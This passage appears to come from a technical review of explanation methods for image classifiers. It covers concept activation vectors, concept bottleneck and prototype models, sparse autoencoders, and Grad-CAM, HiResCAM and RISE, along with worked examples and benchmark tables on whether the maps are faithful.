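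### Turning stripes into a direction

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) works on an existing classifier without retraining it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it so that users can test any concept they can illustrate with pictures. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", a user takes these steps.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the training data, and for one class Kim and colleagues used just 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine.
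2. Run both sets through the network and record the responses of one layer. Each picture becomes a point in that layer's activation space, which has one dimension per response.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped points from the random ones. The vector perpendicular to this separator, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept direction $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the layer's responses move along $v$. This sensitivity is $S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's responses and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score.
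5. Count the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has only two responses, which average (5, 6) for striped pictures and (2, 2) for random ones. If both sets spread equally in all directions, the best separator is perpendicular to the line between the averages. The concept direction is then the difference between the averages, (3, 4), scaled to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8).

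| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| 5 | (2, −2) | −0.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on their size, so photograph 4 counts as much as photograph 1.

The separator divides striped things from other things, and its position depends on the pictures the user chose. The classifier's decision boundary, by contrast, divides zebras from other classes. TCAV also uses only one class score at a time, as Grad-CAM does, so photograph 1 would count in favour of stripes even if moving along $v$ raised the horse score faster than the zebra score.

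Even two random sets of pictures produce a separator and therefore a concept direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard CNN, dots scored highly for zebras, but this test ruled them out. The concepts that passed included stripes for zebras, red for fire engines and "female" for aprons. Each score describes a whole class rather than a single prediction.

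Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to learn which networks depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these accuracy results, while people who saw attention maps for the same networks did little better than chance. This is good evidence of faithfulness, although the test involved only two competing concepts and large differences in how much the networks used them.

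TCAV helped explain why a classifier that graded diabetic eye disease often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. It showed that the classifier's grade 1 score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want the model to give this sign less weight.

### Classifiers with explanations built in

One part of a concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of named concepts, and another part uses those scores to choose a class. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this design on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape for the birds. The paper reported competitive accuracy on both tasks. If the model gets a bird's beak shape wrong, a user can correct that score and have the model recalculate the species.

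The survey *xAI-CV*, by Nguyen and colleagues, lists three drawbacks of the original design: people have to label the concepts, accuracy may fall, and the scores don't show where a concept appears. Label-free versions avoid manual labelling by using CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. The user supplies a list of phrases, and CLIP measures how well each one fits an image.

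The bird results look weaker after a recent audit. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard labels give every bird of a species the same attributes, even if a wing or leg is out of view. They match the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82 per cent of cases. A model could achieve perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species first and then deriving its attributes, which reverses the intended reasoning.

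Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on only the true attributes of each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time, while widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70 per cent. Only one person annotated each photograph, so the attributes are noisy and 37.5 per cent isn't a strict upper limit. But much of the concept models' accuracy probably comes from information that the named attributes don't express.

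Much of this information came from elsewhere in the image. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the network to small local patches, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes often relied on the head. They also found that covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept scores of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector as well as a score.

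A score for "red wing" can therefore be high because the head looks like that of a red-winged species. Correcting such a score may not have the intended effect, because the model has learned to treat it as evidence of the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already raised this problem, using attention maps to show that wing and leg concepts drew on the whole bird.

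Supporters can reply that extra information isn't always a fault. Saralajew and colleagues agree that an incomplete concept list may require some of it, but they want developers to know where it comes from.

Prototype models explain their predictions using example images. A network such as ProtoPNet learns a set of typical parts, called prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training photograph. It compares a new image with every prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results to get the class scores. If a patch matches an albatross beak prototype with a similarity of 3 and the weight is 2, the match adds 6 to the albatross score.

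The user sees the two patches side by side, and nobody has to label any concepts. But the user still has to guess whether the beaks match in shape, colour or both. Saralajew and colleagues note that positions in deep feature maps need not line up with positions in the image, so the location can be misleading too.

### Features found without a list

Sparse autoencoders search for concepts inside a trained network without a list. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One leading explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's responses $a$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, then rebuilds the responses from that list. A common form is

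$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz + d$$

Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $d$ so that $\hat{a}$ stays close to $a$ while most entries of $z$ are zero. Suppose two neurons have responses of 3 and 4. An autoencoder could rebuild them from two features, one for each neuron, with strengths of 3 and 4. If it also has a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can use that feature alone, with a strength of 5. Sparsity favours the second option because it uses one feature instead of two.

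The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a vision-language model what they share. If most of them show aircraft tails against a blue sky, the feature could stand for the tail, the sky or both. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that such images may look coherent without showing that the feature affects the classifier's output.

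*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes a way to name features without example images. The method feeds a blank white image to a vision encoder, artificially activates one feature, and has a language model describe the result. Since the image is blank, the description can't come from objects in the picture. But the method requires a language model that can take the encoder's output as input, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't have.

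### Attaching words to regions

Some newer methods combine attention maps with concepts. TextCAM, for example, reuses CAM's weights to produce words. For each feature map $k$, it finds the training images with the strongest and weakest responses, represents them with CLIP, and calculates the direction $p_k$ in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. It then adds up these directions:

$$T_c(x) = \sum_k w_k^c\, \bar{a}_k\, p_k$$

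Here $w_k^c$ is the CAM weight and $\bar{a}_k$ is the average response of the feature map. CAM uses the same weights to add up the maps themselves, which preserves the positions of features but not their meaning. TextCAM averages over positions, estimates the meaning, and selects a few words whose CLIP vectors best match the total.

Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on 100 new images for each of the shape and colour classifiers, adding yellow cylinders to some images as distractions. TextCAM's top word, such as "cube" for the shape classifier or "blue" for the colour classifier, was correct every time. But there were only six candidate words, and each classifier's task was unusually simple.

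Zhao and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on objects whose colour predicted their shape 90 per cent of the time. Setting 175 of its 2,048 features to zero raised its accuracy on colour-balanced images from 75.7 to 84.3 per cent. TextCAM's most frequent words shifted from colours to shapes, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed in the same places. This strongly supports the claim that the evidence a model uses can change while its location stays the same. It doesn't show that TextCAM can find the features responsible for a shortcut, because the researchers chose those features with a separate colour classifier.

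In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) aim to give each concept a name, a region and a contribution to the class score. They add a branch to the classifier and train the branch to reproduce CLIP's representation of each image from the classifier's feature maps. The similarity between the branch's output and a phrase such as "blue" gives a concept score, and Grad-CAM applied to that score gives the region. To measure the contribution, they take the feature-map averages most important to the concept, replace them one at a time with a neutral value, and record how far the class probability falls.

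The regions were compared with hand-drawn outlines in the Broden dataset. The table shows how often the region matched the outline well enough to count as a hit. The tests used ResNet-50 and counted the best of up to four candidate regions per concept. The two rival methods link concepts to individual feature maps.

| Concept type | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 43.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% |
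| Part | 18.5% | 11.3% | 5.2% |
| Colour | 11.4% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Material | 25.5% | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| Average | 24.7% | 19.9% | 11.4% |

CE-FAM did better on average but worst on colour, one of the properties that heatmaps show least well. Its average fell to 14.9 per cent when only the top-ranked region counted, still ahead of the others. These figures measure whether a region contains the named concept, not whether the classifier used that concept.

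One example does address whether a classifier uses a concept. The classifier mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class, and covering the yellow regions of the photograph corrected the prediction.

### Changing one concept at a time

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) ask how likely it is that changing one concept would change the label. They call this the probability of sufficiency. A causal model of the concepts determines what else should change. For example, making a person older also makes grey hair more likely. An image generator then edits the photograph, and the classifier labels the result.

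Bjøru and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs. For faces that the classifier labelled "young", adding grey hair had a 31.8 per cent probability of changing the label to "old", compared with 0.2 per cent for adding glasses. The probability for grey hair was 58.0 per cent for men and 18.1 per cent for women. When they ran Grad-CAM on two of the photographs, it highlighted a man's chin and the area around a woman's eyes, but did not show why these areas mattered. Adding grey hair alone was enough to change the man's label.

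They also compared their results with TCAV on photographs of young people that an attractiveness classifier had labelled "not attractive". In the table, sufficiency is the probability that the change would reverse this label, and TCAV is the share of images whose "attractive" score would rise.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | TCAV, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.977 |
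| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.000 | 0.796 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 0.646 |
| Add a smile | 0.242 | 0.642 | 0.181 | 0.588 |

Arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV scores, but changing them almost never changed the label. This is partly because TCAV counts any increase in the classifier's score, however small. Bjøru and colleagues suggest another reason is that TCAV learns its direction from real photographs, in which arched eyebrows may be correlated with other features, whereas the generator is supposed to change only the eyebrows.

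The sufficiency figures depend on how well the generator does this, and Bjøru and colleagues checked it only by inspecting the images. They acknowledge that its grey-haired faces were worse, which may have affected the results. They also relied partly on a language model to decide which concepts cause which, so the figures are best treated as a demonstration of the method.

### Missing concepts, unused concepts and borrowed words

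The most obvious objection to concept-based explanations is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. Kim and colleagues accept that no interpretation will cover every human concept. A developer who tested the cat classifier from the red-dot experiment only for fur, ears and whiskers would not learn whether the classifier relied on the dot. An attention map could reveal the dot even if nobody had thought to test for it, so maps are still worth using alongside concepts.

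Kuroki and Yamasaki warn that irrelevant concepts add noise, so a longer list of concepts helps only up to a point. Bjøru and colleagues advise against limiting the list to concepts that ought to matter, since this could hide unwanted behaviour. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list, but someone still has to name the features they find.

Another objection is that a classifier may be able to read a concept from a layer even if the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose the earlier "husky" network, with weights (3, 4), represents "snow" along the direction (0.8, −0.6) in the same feature space. A linear classifier could detect snow perfectly along this direction, but moving along it changes the husky score by 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. TCAV can detect this because it measures the effect on the class score. It can still mislead if the direction it learns for snow also captures something correlated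 with snow, such as the shape of a sledge.

Researchers can test what a sparse autoencoder feature does by changing it and measuring the effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studies language models, says that causal claims require this kind of intervention. It cites earlier work in which changing a feature had effects that the contexts activating it did not predict.

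Labels from a vision-language model may describe the image instead of the classifier. This risk is greatest in the CAM-plus-language-model pipeline, where the language model receives only a masked image and a label. CE-FAM's branch reads the classifier's feature maps, but it is trained to imitate CLIP, so it could detect a fish in them even if the classifier didn't use fish in its predictions. Kuroki and Yamasaki also note that CLIP tends to favour prominent features over fine details.

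TextCAM gave different words for two classifiers on the same image, so the words must depend at least partly on the classifier. CE-FAM's contribution score measures the effect on the classifier's own output. But Kuroki and Yamasaki have no ground truth for these contributions, and the feature maps that carry "fish" may also carry other information. A stricter check is to change the named property in the image and run the classifier again, as Bjøru and colleagues do.

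## Whether the highlighted region is what the model used

Defenders of attention maps argue that a map shows the evidence the model used, including evidence a person would reject. Critics reply that a heatmap can highlight pixels the model did not use. For Grad-CAM, much of the dispute is about one step of the calculation.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all the cells of a feature map and multiplies the map by that average. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each with a response of 4. The class score rises by 1 for every unit of response in the first cell and does not depend on the second, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. The second cell looks as important as the first, although changing it would not affect the score.

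HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each response by the gradient in the same cell and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c(u) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(u)}\, A^k(u)$$

In the example, HiResCAM gives (4, 0).

With several feature maps, averaging can reverse the sign of a cell's contribution. The table applies both methods to the "husky" example that introduced Grad-CAM, with two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid. It shows the values before the ReLU removes the negative ones.

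| Cell | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3.2 |
| Top right | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Bottom left | −1 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 |

Grad-CAM marks the top right cell as weak support for "husky" and leaves the bottom right blank. HiResCAM does the reverse.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this flaw matters in a realistic network. They modified VGG-16 so that it could not use the bottom of the image. The last convolutional layer of their version produces 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and every cell feeds into a fully connected layer. They fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could influence the answer.

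The part of the photograph that cannot affect the output is smaller than those nine rows suggest. Each cell responds to a large area of the image, so the top five rows of cells also respond to pixels further down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the output. The network was still reasonably accurate, with a correct top prediction for 66.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the block.

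They then made two sets of test images, each with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined pairs of ImageNet photographs with the same label. For STACK-GEN, they used generative models to produce pictures with two objects. They measured how much of each map lay in the blind strip by

$$\mu = \frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{blind}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2}$$

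Here $\Lambda$ is the map enlarged to the size of the image, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A map with no value in the blind strip scores 0. On the scale below, a completely uniform map would score about 49, although the strip covers only 24 per cent of the image. A score of 22.7 therefore does not mean that 22.7 per cent of the map's total value is in the strip.

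| Method | STACK-MIX (μ × 100) | STACK-GEN (μ × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the blind strip, and EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform map would have. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they also give each feature map a single weight, so they have the same flaw. An object in the strip activates the feature maps whether or not the classifier uses those cells, and because the weight applies to the whole map, this activation appears in the heatmap.

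HiResCAM's perfect score follows from its formula, because the class score doesn't depend on the bottom nine rows of cells and the gradients there are therefore zero. This proves only that HiResCAM avoids this particular error. The top five rows of cells line up with roughly the first 80 rows of pixels, so a HiResCAM map for this network is nearly blank below that point, even though pixels as far down as row 170 can influence the answer. Like the other methods, HiResCAM treats each cell as representing only the block of pixels directly beneath it.

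Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. They considered the network before training, when its weights are random, and disconnected the lower half of the feature maps from the linear layer. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the corresponding patch of the image is not entirely black. The guaranteed minimum for this expected value depends on the pixel values in the patch, whether or not the network can use them.

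The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only untrained networks. With random weights, the sum behind each Grad-CAM value is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The trained VGG shows that the problem can persist after training, even without the deliberate fine-tuning that Heo and colleagues used in 2019 to make a network's Grad-CAM maps unreliable.

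### Networks that avoid the averaging problem

Averaging the gradient does no harm if it is the same in every cell, as it is in networks that end with global average pooling and a single linear layer, the design CAM requires. For these networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3 all end this way, as does ResNet18, one of the two classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues used to compare vision-language models with human judges. The objection is therefore serious for VGG networks and for maps taken from earlier layers, but it doesn't apply to the usual Grad-CAM maps of many common CNNs.

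A map can be poor even without this flaw. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, examined networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers from images showing each wafer as a small grid of working and defective chips. For a ResNet18 with added attention modules, they computed the Grad-CAM map at the layer that feeds the classifier, where HiResCAM should give the same result. The map had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Its average correlation with the positions of the defective chips was 0.04.

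That correlation alone doesn't prove the map is unfaithful, because the network might have relied on something other than the defects. But Jia and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which measures the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.49 for this network and RISE scored 0.09, so RISE had evidently found pixels that mattered more to the output.

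### RISE's noise and masks

RISE doesn't weight feature maps, so the averaging problem can't affect it. In the modified VGG, hiding the blind strip wouldn't change the model's output, so pixels there would get roughly the average value, apart from noise and some spill from neighbouring mask cells.

RISE maps can vary considerably depending on which random masks are used. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) adapted RISE to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and compared maps of the same forecast made from independent random sets of masks. With 32 masks, two maps were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.06. With 1,024 masks, the average correlation was 0.68.

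These figures fit the usual rule that doubling the samples halves the variance of the noise. Starting from 0.68 at 1,024 masks, the rule predicts 0.06 at 32 and about 0.89 at 4,096. Koprolin and colleagues did find 0.06 at 32. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000 masks for photographs, so their maps should be much more stable. The exact figures don't apply to those maps, however, because the weather version used a grid of 18 by 36 cells and the original used 7 by 7.

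Koprolin and colleagues also changed the formula. For masks that show or hide a pixel completely, the new formula gives the average output when the pixel is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The cells in the earlier four-mask example change from 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. A value of zero now means that the average output is the same whether the pixel is visible or hidden, and being visible in more masks no longer inflates a pixel's value.

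A RISE map depends on what replaces the hidden pixels, however many masks it uses. The original RISE uses black, while Koprolin and colleagues blend in a blurred copy of the input. Neither is neutral for every image. On a wafer map, zero already means background, so setting pixels to zero removes a defect cleanly, but blacking out part of a black dog changes the image very little. Masked images also differ from the training data, so a classifier trained on whole photographs may respond to the dark patches themselves, and RISE will attribute the resulting change in score to whichever pixels were visible.

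The audit by Jia and colleagues shows how much RISE's performance can vary. They tested it on the wafers and on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products such as carpets and transistors, which the networks classified as good or defective. They compared RISE with Grad-CAM on three of the networks. On ViT-Tiny, a transformer, they compared it with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

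| Network | Wafers: comparison method | Wafers: RISE | Products: comparison method | Products: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

RISE did best for every network on the wafers, but it did much worse than Grad-CAM on the product photographs. Finer masks didn't reliably help. When Jia and colleagues replaced the 8 by 8 grid with a 16 by 16 grid, the score for ViT-Tiny rose from 0.66 to 0.99, although they tested the finer grid on only 50 images. They did not try more masks or another fill value on these photographs.

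One possible explanation is that the black areas left by masking look like defects in the carpet. If the network classifies nearly every masked photograph as defective, RISE gives all the masks about the same weight, and the map is mostly noise. Grad-CAM would avoid this problem because it never masks the photograph. A simple test is to record the network's outputs for the masked images before trusting the map.

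### Repairing the maps

Supporters of attention maps can respond to these faults by building better maps. HiResCAM removes the averaging error, and other methods address different weaknesses.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, addressed the problem of maps that barely change when the user asks about a different class. For each photograph, they made maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes and compared the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. Grad-CAM passed for one of the four networks, Score-CAM for three, and their own method, CASE, for all four.

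CASE averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. Suppose one feature map responds to thick fur and another to pale eyes. The gradient for "husky" is (3, 1), and the average gradient for the similar breeds is (2, 0). Removing the shared direction leaves (0, 1), so only the eyes remain on the map.

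This can remove too much. In the example, thick fur raised the husky score by 3 and the other scores by only 2, so it favoured the husky. Comparing the scores directly, as in Finer-CAM, would keep both the fur and the eyes, because the gradient of the husky score minus the average of the other scores is (1, 1).

Two random maps would easily pass the overlap test, because they would share only about 5 per cent of their brightest pixels. A faithful method could fail it if the evidence for both classes was in the same place. The result also depends on the layer. Grad-CAM passed for DenseNet-201 when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, but not when they used the normalisation layer after it. In a separate test, they removed the brightest 5 per cent of pixels and measured the fall in confidence. CASE was generally competitive, but for VGG-19, confidence fell more when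 they removed the pixels chosen by LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

In *DiffCAM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues make a different criticism, that CAM-based methods look for the fastest way to change the output and ignore how an image differs from real examples of other classes. Their example is a student who writes as well as those who passed a language test but fails it because of poor reading. If the classifier gives writing more weight, a gradient-based explanation attributes the failure to writing, while DiffCAM attributes it to reading.

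To do this, DiffCAM compares the image's features $z$ with those of a set of reference images. The weights for the feature maps are

$$w = S^{-1}(z - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the reference features and $S$ measures how they vary. A feature gets a large weight if the image is unusual in that respect and the reference images are similar to one another. For example, if the image differs from the average by 1 on two independent features, and the first varies four times as much as the second, the second gets four times the weight.

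DiffCAM's formula uses neither the class score nor the weights of the classifier's final layer. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because DiffCAM also works for networks without a classifier. But it means that DiffCAM can highlight a feature that has no weight in the final layer. DiffCAM explains how the image differs from others in the network's feature space, which may not be why the network assigned the label.

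Ordinary CAM-based methods combine all the feature maps, including those that the prediction doesn't need. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a small set that is sufficient to preserve the label. It uses delta debugging, which programmers use to isolate the part of an input that makes a program fail. For example, if the prediction needs only the second and fourth of eight feature maps, the search should leave out the other six.

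1. Set maps 5 to 8 to zero. The label stays the same, so discard them.
2. Set maps 1 and 2 to zero, then restore them and do the same with maps 3 and 4. The label changes each time, so neither pair can go.
3. Try one map at a time. Maps 1 and 3 can go, but maps 2 and 4 must stay.

DD-CAM then weights each remaining map by how far the class score falls without it. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the overlap between its heatmaps and boxes drawn by radiologists was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for Grad-CAM and 0.18 for the next-best method. DD-CAM therefore agrees much better with radiologists, but this agreement doesn't establish what the network used.

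The selected set may not be the only one that preserves the label. For networks with a single linear layer, Khadka and colleagues also test each feature map just once, which can leave unnecessary maps in the set. Suppose three maps contribute 5, 5 and −9 to the winning class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 1. Removing either of the first two would change the label, so both stay. Removing the third raises the lead to 10, so either of the first two would now be enough alone, but neither is tested again. DD-CAM also keeps or removes whole feature maps in CNNs, so it could still highlight the blind strip in the modified VGG.

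*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduced RefineCAM to address the low resolution of CAM maps. An early layer might have 56 by 56 cells where the last layer has 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, but its maps tend to be noisy and less specific to the class. RefineCAM enlarges maps from an early layer and several later ones to the size of the image, then multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map, so one with values of 0.9 and 0.1 ends up with 0.09. RefineCAM can't restore an important region if one of the maps misses it.

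Domeniconi and colleagues evaluated RefineCAM with their own score, ARCC, on which higher is better. Refinement raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 for ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for Swin-Tiny. It made Guided Grad-CAM worse for all four networks. The unrefined maps came from an early layer, so the gains don't show that RefineCAM is better than an ordinary map from the last layer.

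All these methods still return a region. The shape and colour classifiers that Zhao and colleagues compared end in layers for which HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map, so HiResCAM could not have distinguished them either. A sharper map would have outlined the same object more precisely without showing whether the classifier used its shape or its colour.

### Randomising the network

Claims that a repair makes maps more faithful depend on how researchers measure faithfulness. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing a map by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

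Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes this check, and Li and colleagues report that DiffCAM does too. Koprolin and colleagues randomised the weather model 15 times, and the RISE maps became almost constant every time. Plain gradient maps did so in 10 of the 15 runs and kept only negligible structure in the other five.

The check can expose a method whose maps don't depend on the model, but it can't confirm that a map highlights the right region. Grad-CAM passes because random weights change both the feature maps and the numbers that multiply them. It would pass even if the original map had highlighted part of the image that couldn't affect the network's output. Koprolin and colleagues therefore treat the check as necessary but insufficient.

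### Deletion, insertion and the choice of fill

Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they change the image and rerun the model. But they share RISE's problems with fill values and unfamiliar images. Jia and colleagues ran the deletion test twice on the same wafer networks, replacing the removed pixels first with zeros and then with blurred versions of the originals.

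| Network and method | Zero fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 |

ViT-Tiny had by far the best score when the fill was zeros but came third when it was a blur, while ResNet18 moved from third to first. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which would lower the score of a map that had located the defect precisely. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a specific combination of model, explanation method and fill, and that researchers should always report the fill.

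Deletion and insertion tests can also rank methods differently. For ResNet18 on the product photographs, RISE scored much worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, where lower is better (0.89 against 0.41), but scored better on insertion, where higher is better (0.91 against 0.85). A researcher could have made either method look superior by reporting only one of these tests.

RISE may also have an advantage when the test replaces removed pixels the same way RISE's masks do. RISE ranks pixels by how the output responds when it darkens parts of the image, and the deletion test then darkens the pixels in that order. This overlap makes Petsiuk and colleagues' finding that RISE beats Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion less independent than a comparison based on another kind of evidence. It doesn't invalidate the finding, because sensitivity to removal is a real property of the model.

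Deletion scores can also mislead when an image contains duplicate evidence. Suppose a dog's face and body are each enough for the network to classify the image as a husky. Removing the face leaves the husky probability high, so a map that ranks the face first gets a poor deletion score, even if the network used the face in the original photograph.

### Useless maps and known answers

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the measures by giving them useless maps. In one map, every pixel was 0.5 except for one at 0 and another at 1. This map scored well on Average Drop, a common measure that multiplies the image by the map and records how much the model's confidence falls. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, and the networks could still recognise most of what it showed.

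The same map fooled ADCC, which was supposed to be harder to cheat. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities: how little confidence falls, how small the map is, and how similar the map remains when the method runs again on the masked image. If darkening the photograph costs no confidence, the useless map scores 1, 0.5 and 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1}} = 0.75$$

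In tests by Khadka and colleagues on three VGG networks, DD-CAM scored 0.79 on ADCC and Grad-CAM scored 0.74. A uniform grey map could therefore have matched Grad-CAM and come close to DD-CAM, so the difference between their scores is weak evidence of faithfulness. Khadka and colleagues also reported a deletion-style measure, on which DD-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, 0.54 to 0.51.

ARCC replaces Average Drop with a measure called ROAD. ROAD removes the most important pixels in one run and the least important in another, fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surroundings, and compares the model's confidence in the two runs. A useless map should give similar results in both runs, and so a low score. But ROAD depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in one map to the power of one eighth, much more of the map became bright, but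 the ranking didn't change. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

To find out which measure was most reliable, they created images for which they knew the right answer. Each image showed a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could predict the label. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate on backgrounds that were not in the training data, which suggests that they had learned to use the shapes.

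Domeniconi and colleagues then applied ten explanation methods to four networks and checked which measures gave the best scores to the maps that most resembled the true shapes. ARCC did best and Average Drop worst. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well.

These experiments support ARCC over Average Drop, but the known answer is only approximate, because a network might distinguish a triangle from a square by one corner. A faithful map of that corner would score lower for omitting the rest of the shape. ARCC also gives higher scores to small maps, which favours RefineCAM because multiplying values below 1 makes a map darker. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes.

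The modified VGG is a narrower test on more realistic images. No pixel in the blind strip can affect the network's answer, whatever fill value or scoring formula a researcher uses. But the test can't show which of the visible pixels the network used, so a map could pass and still be wrong about them.

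## Whether the region tells you what would change the decision

A faithful map highlights the pixels the model used. If it highlights a pen mark on a scan, a pathologist may want to know what the classifier would predict without the mark. The map may not show this, because it was computed for the original image, which includes the mark.

### Either region or both

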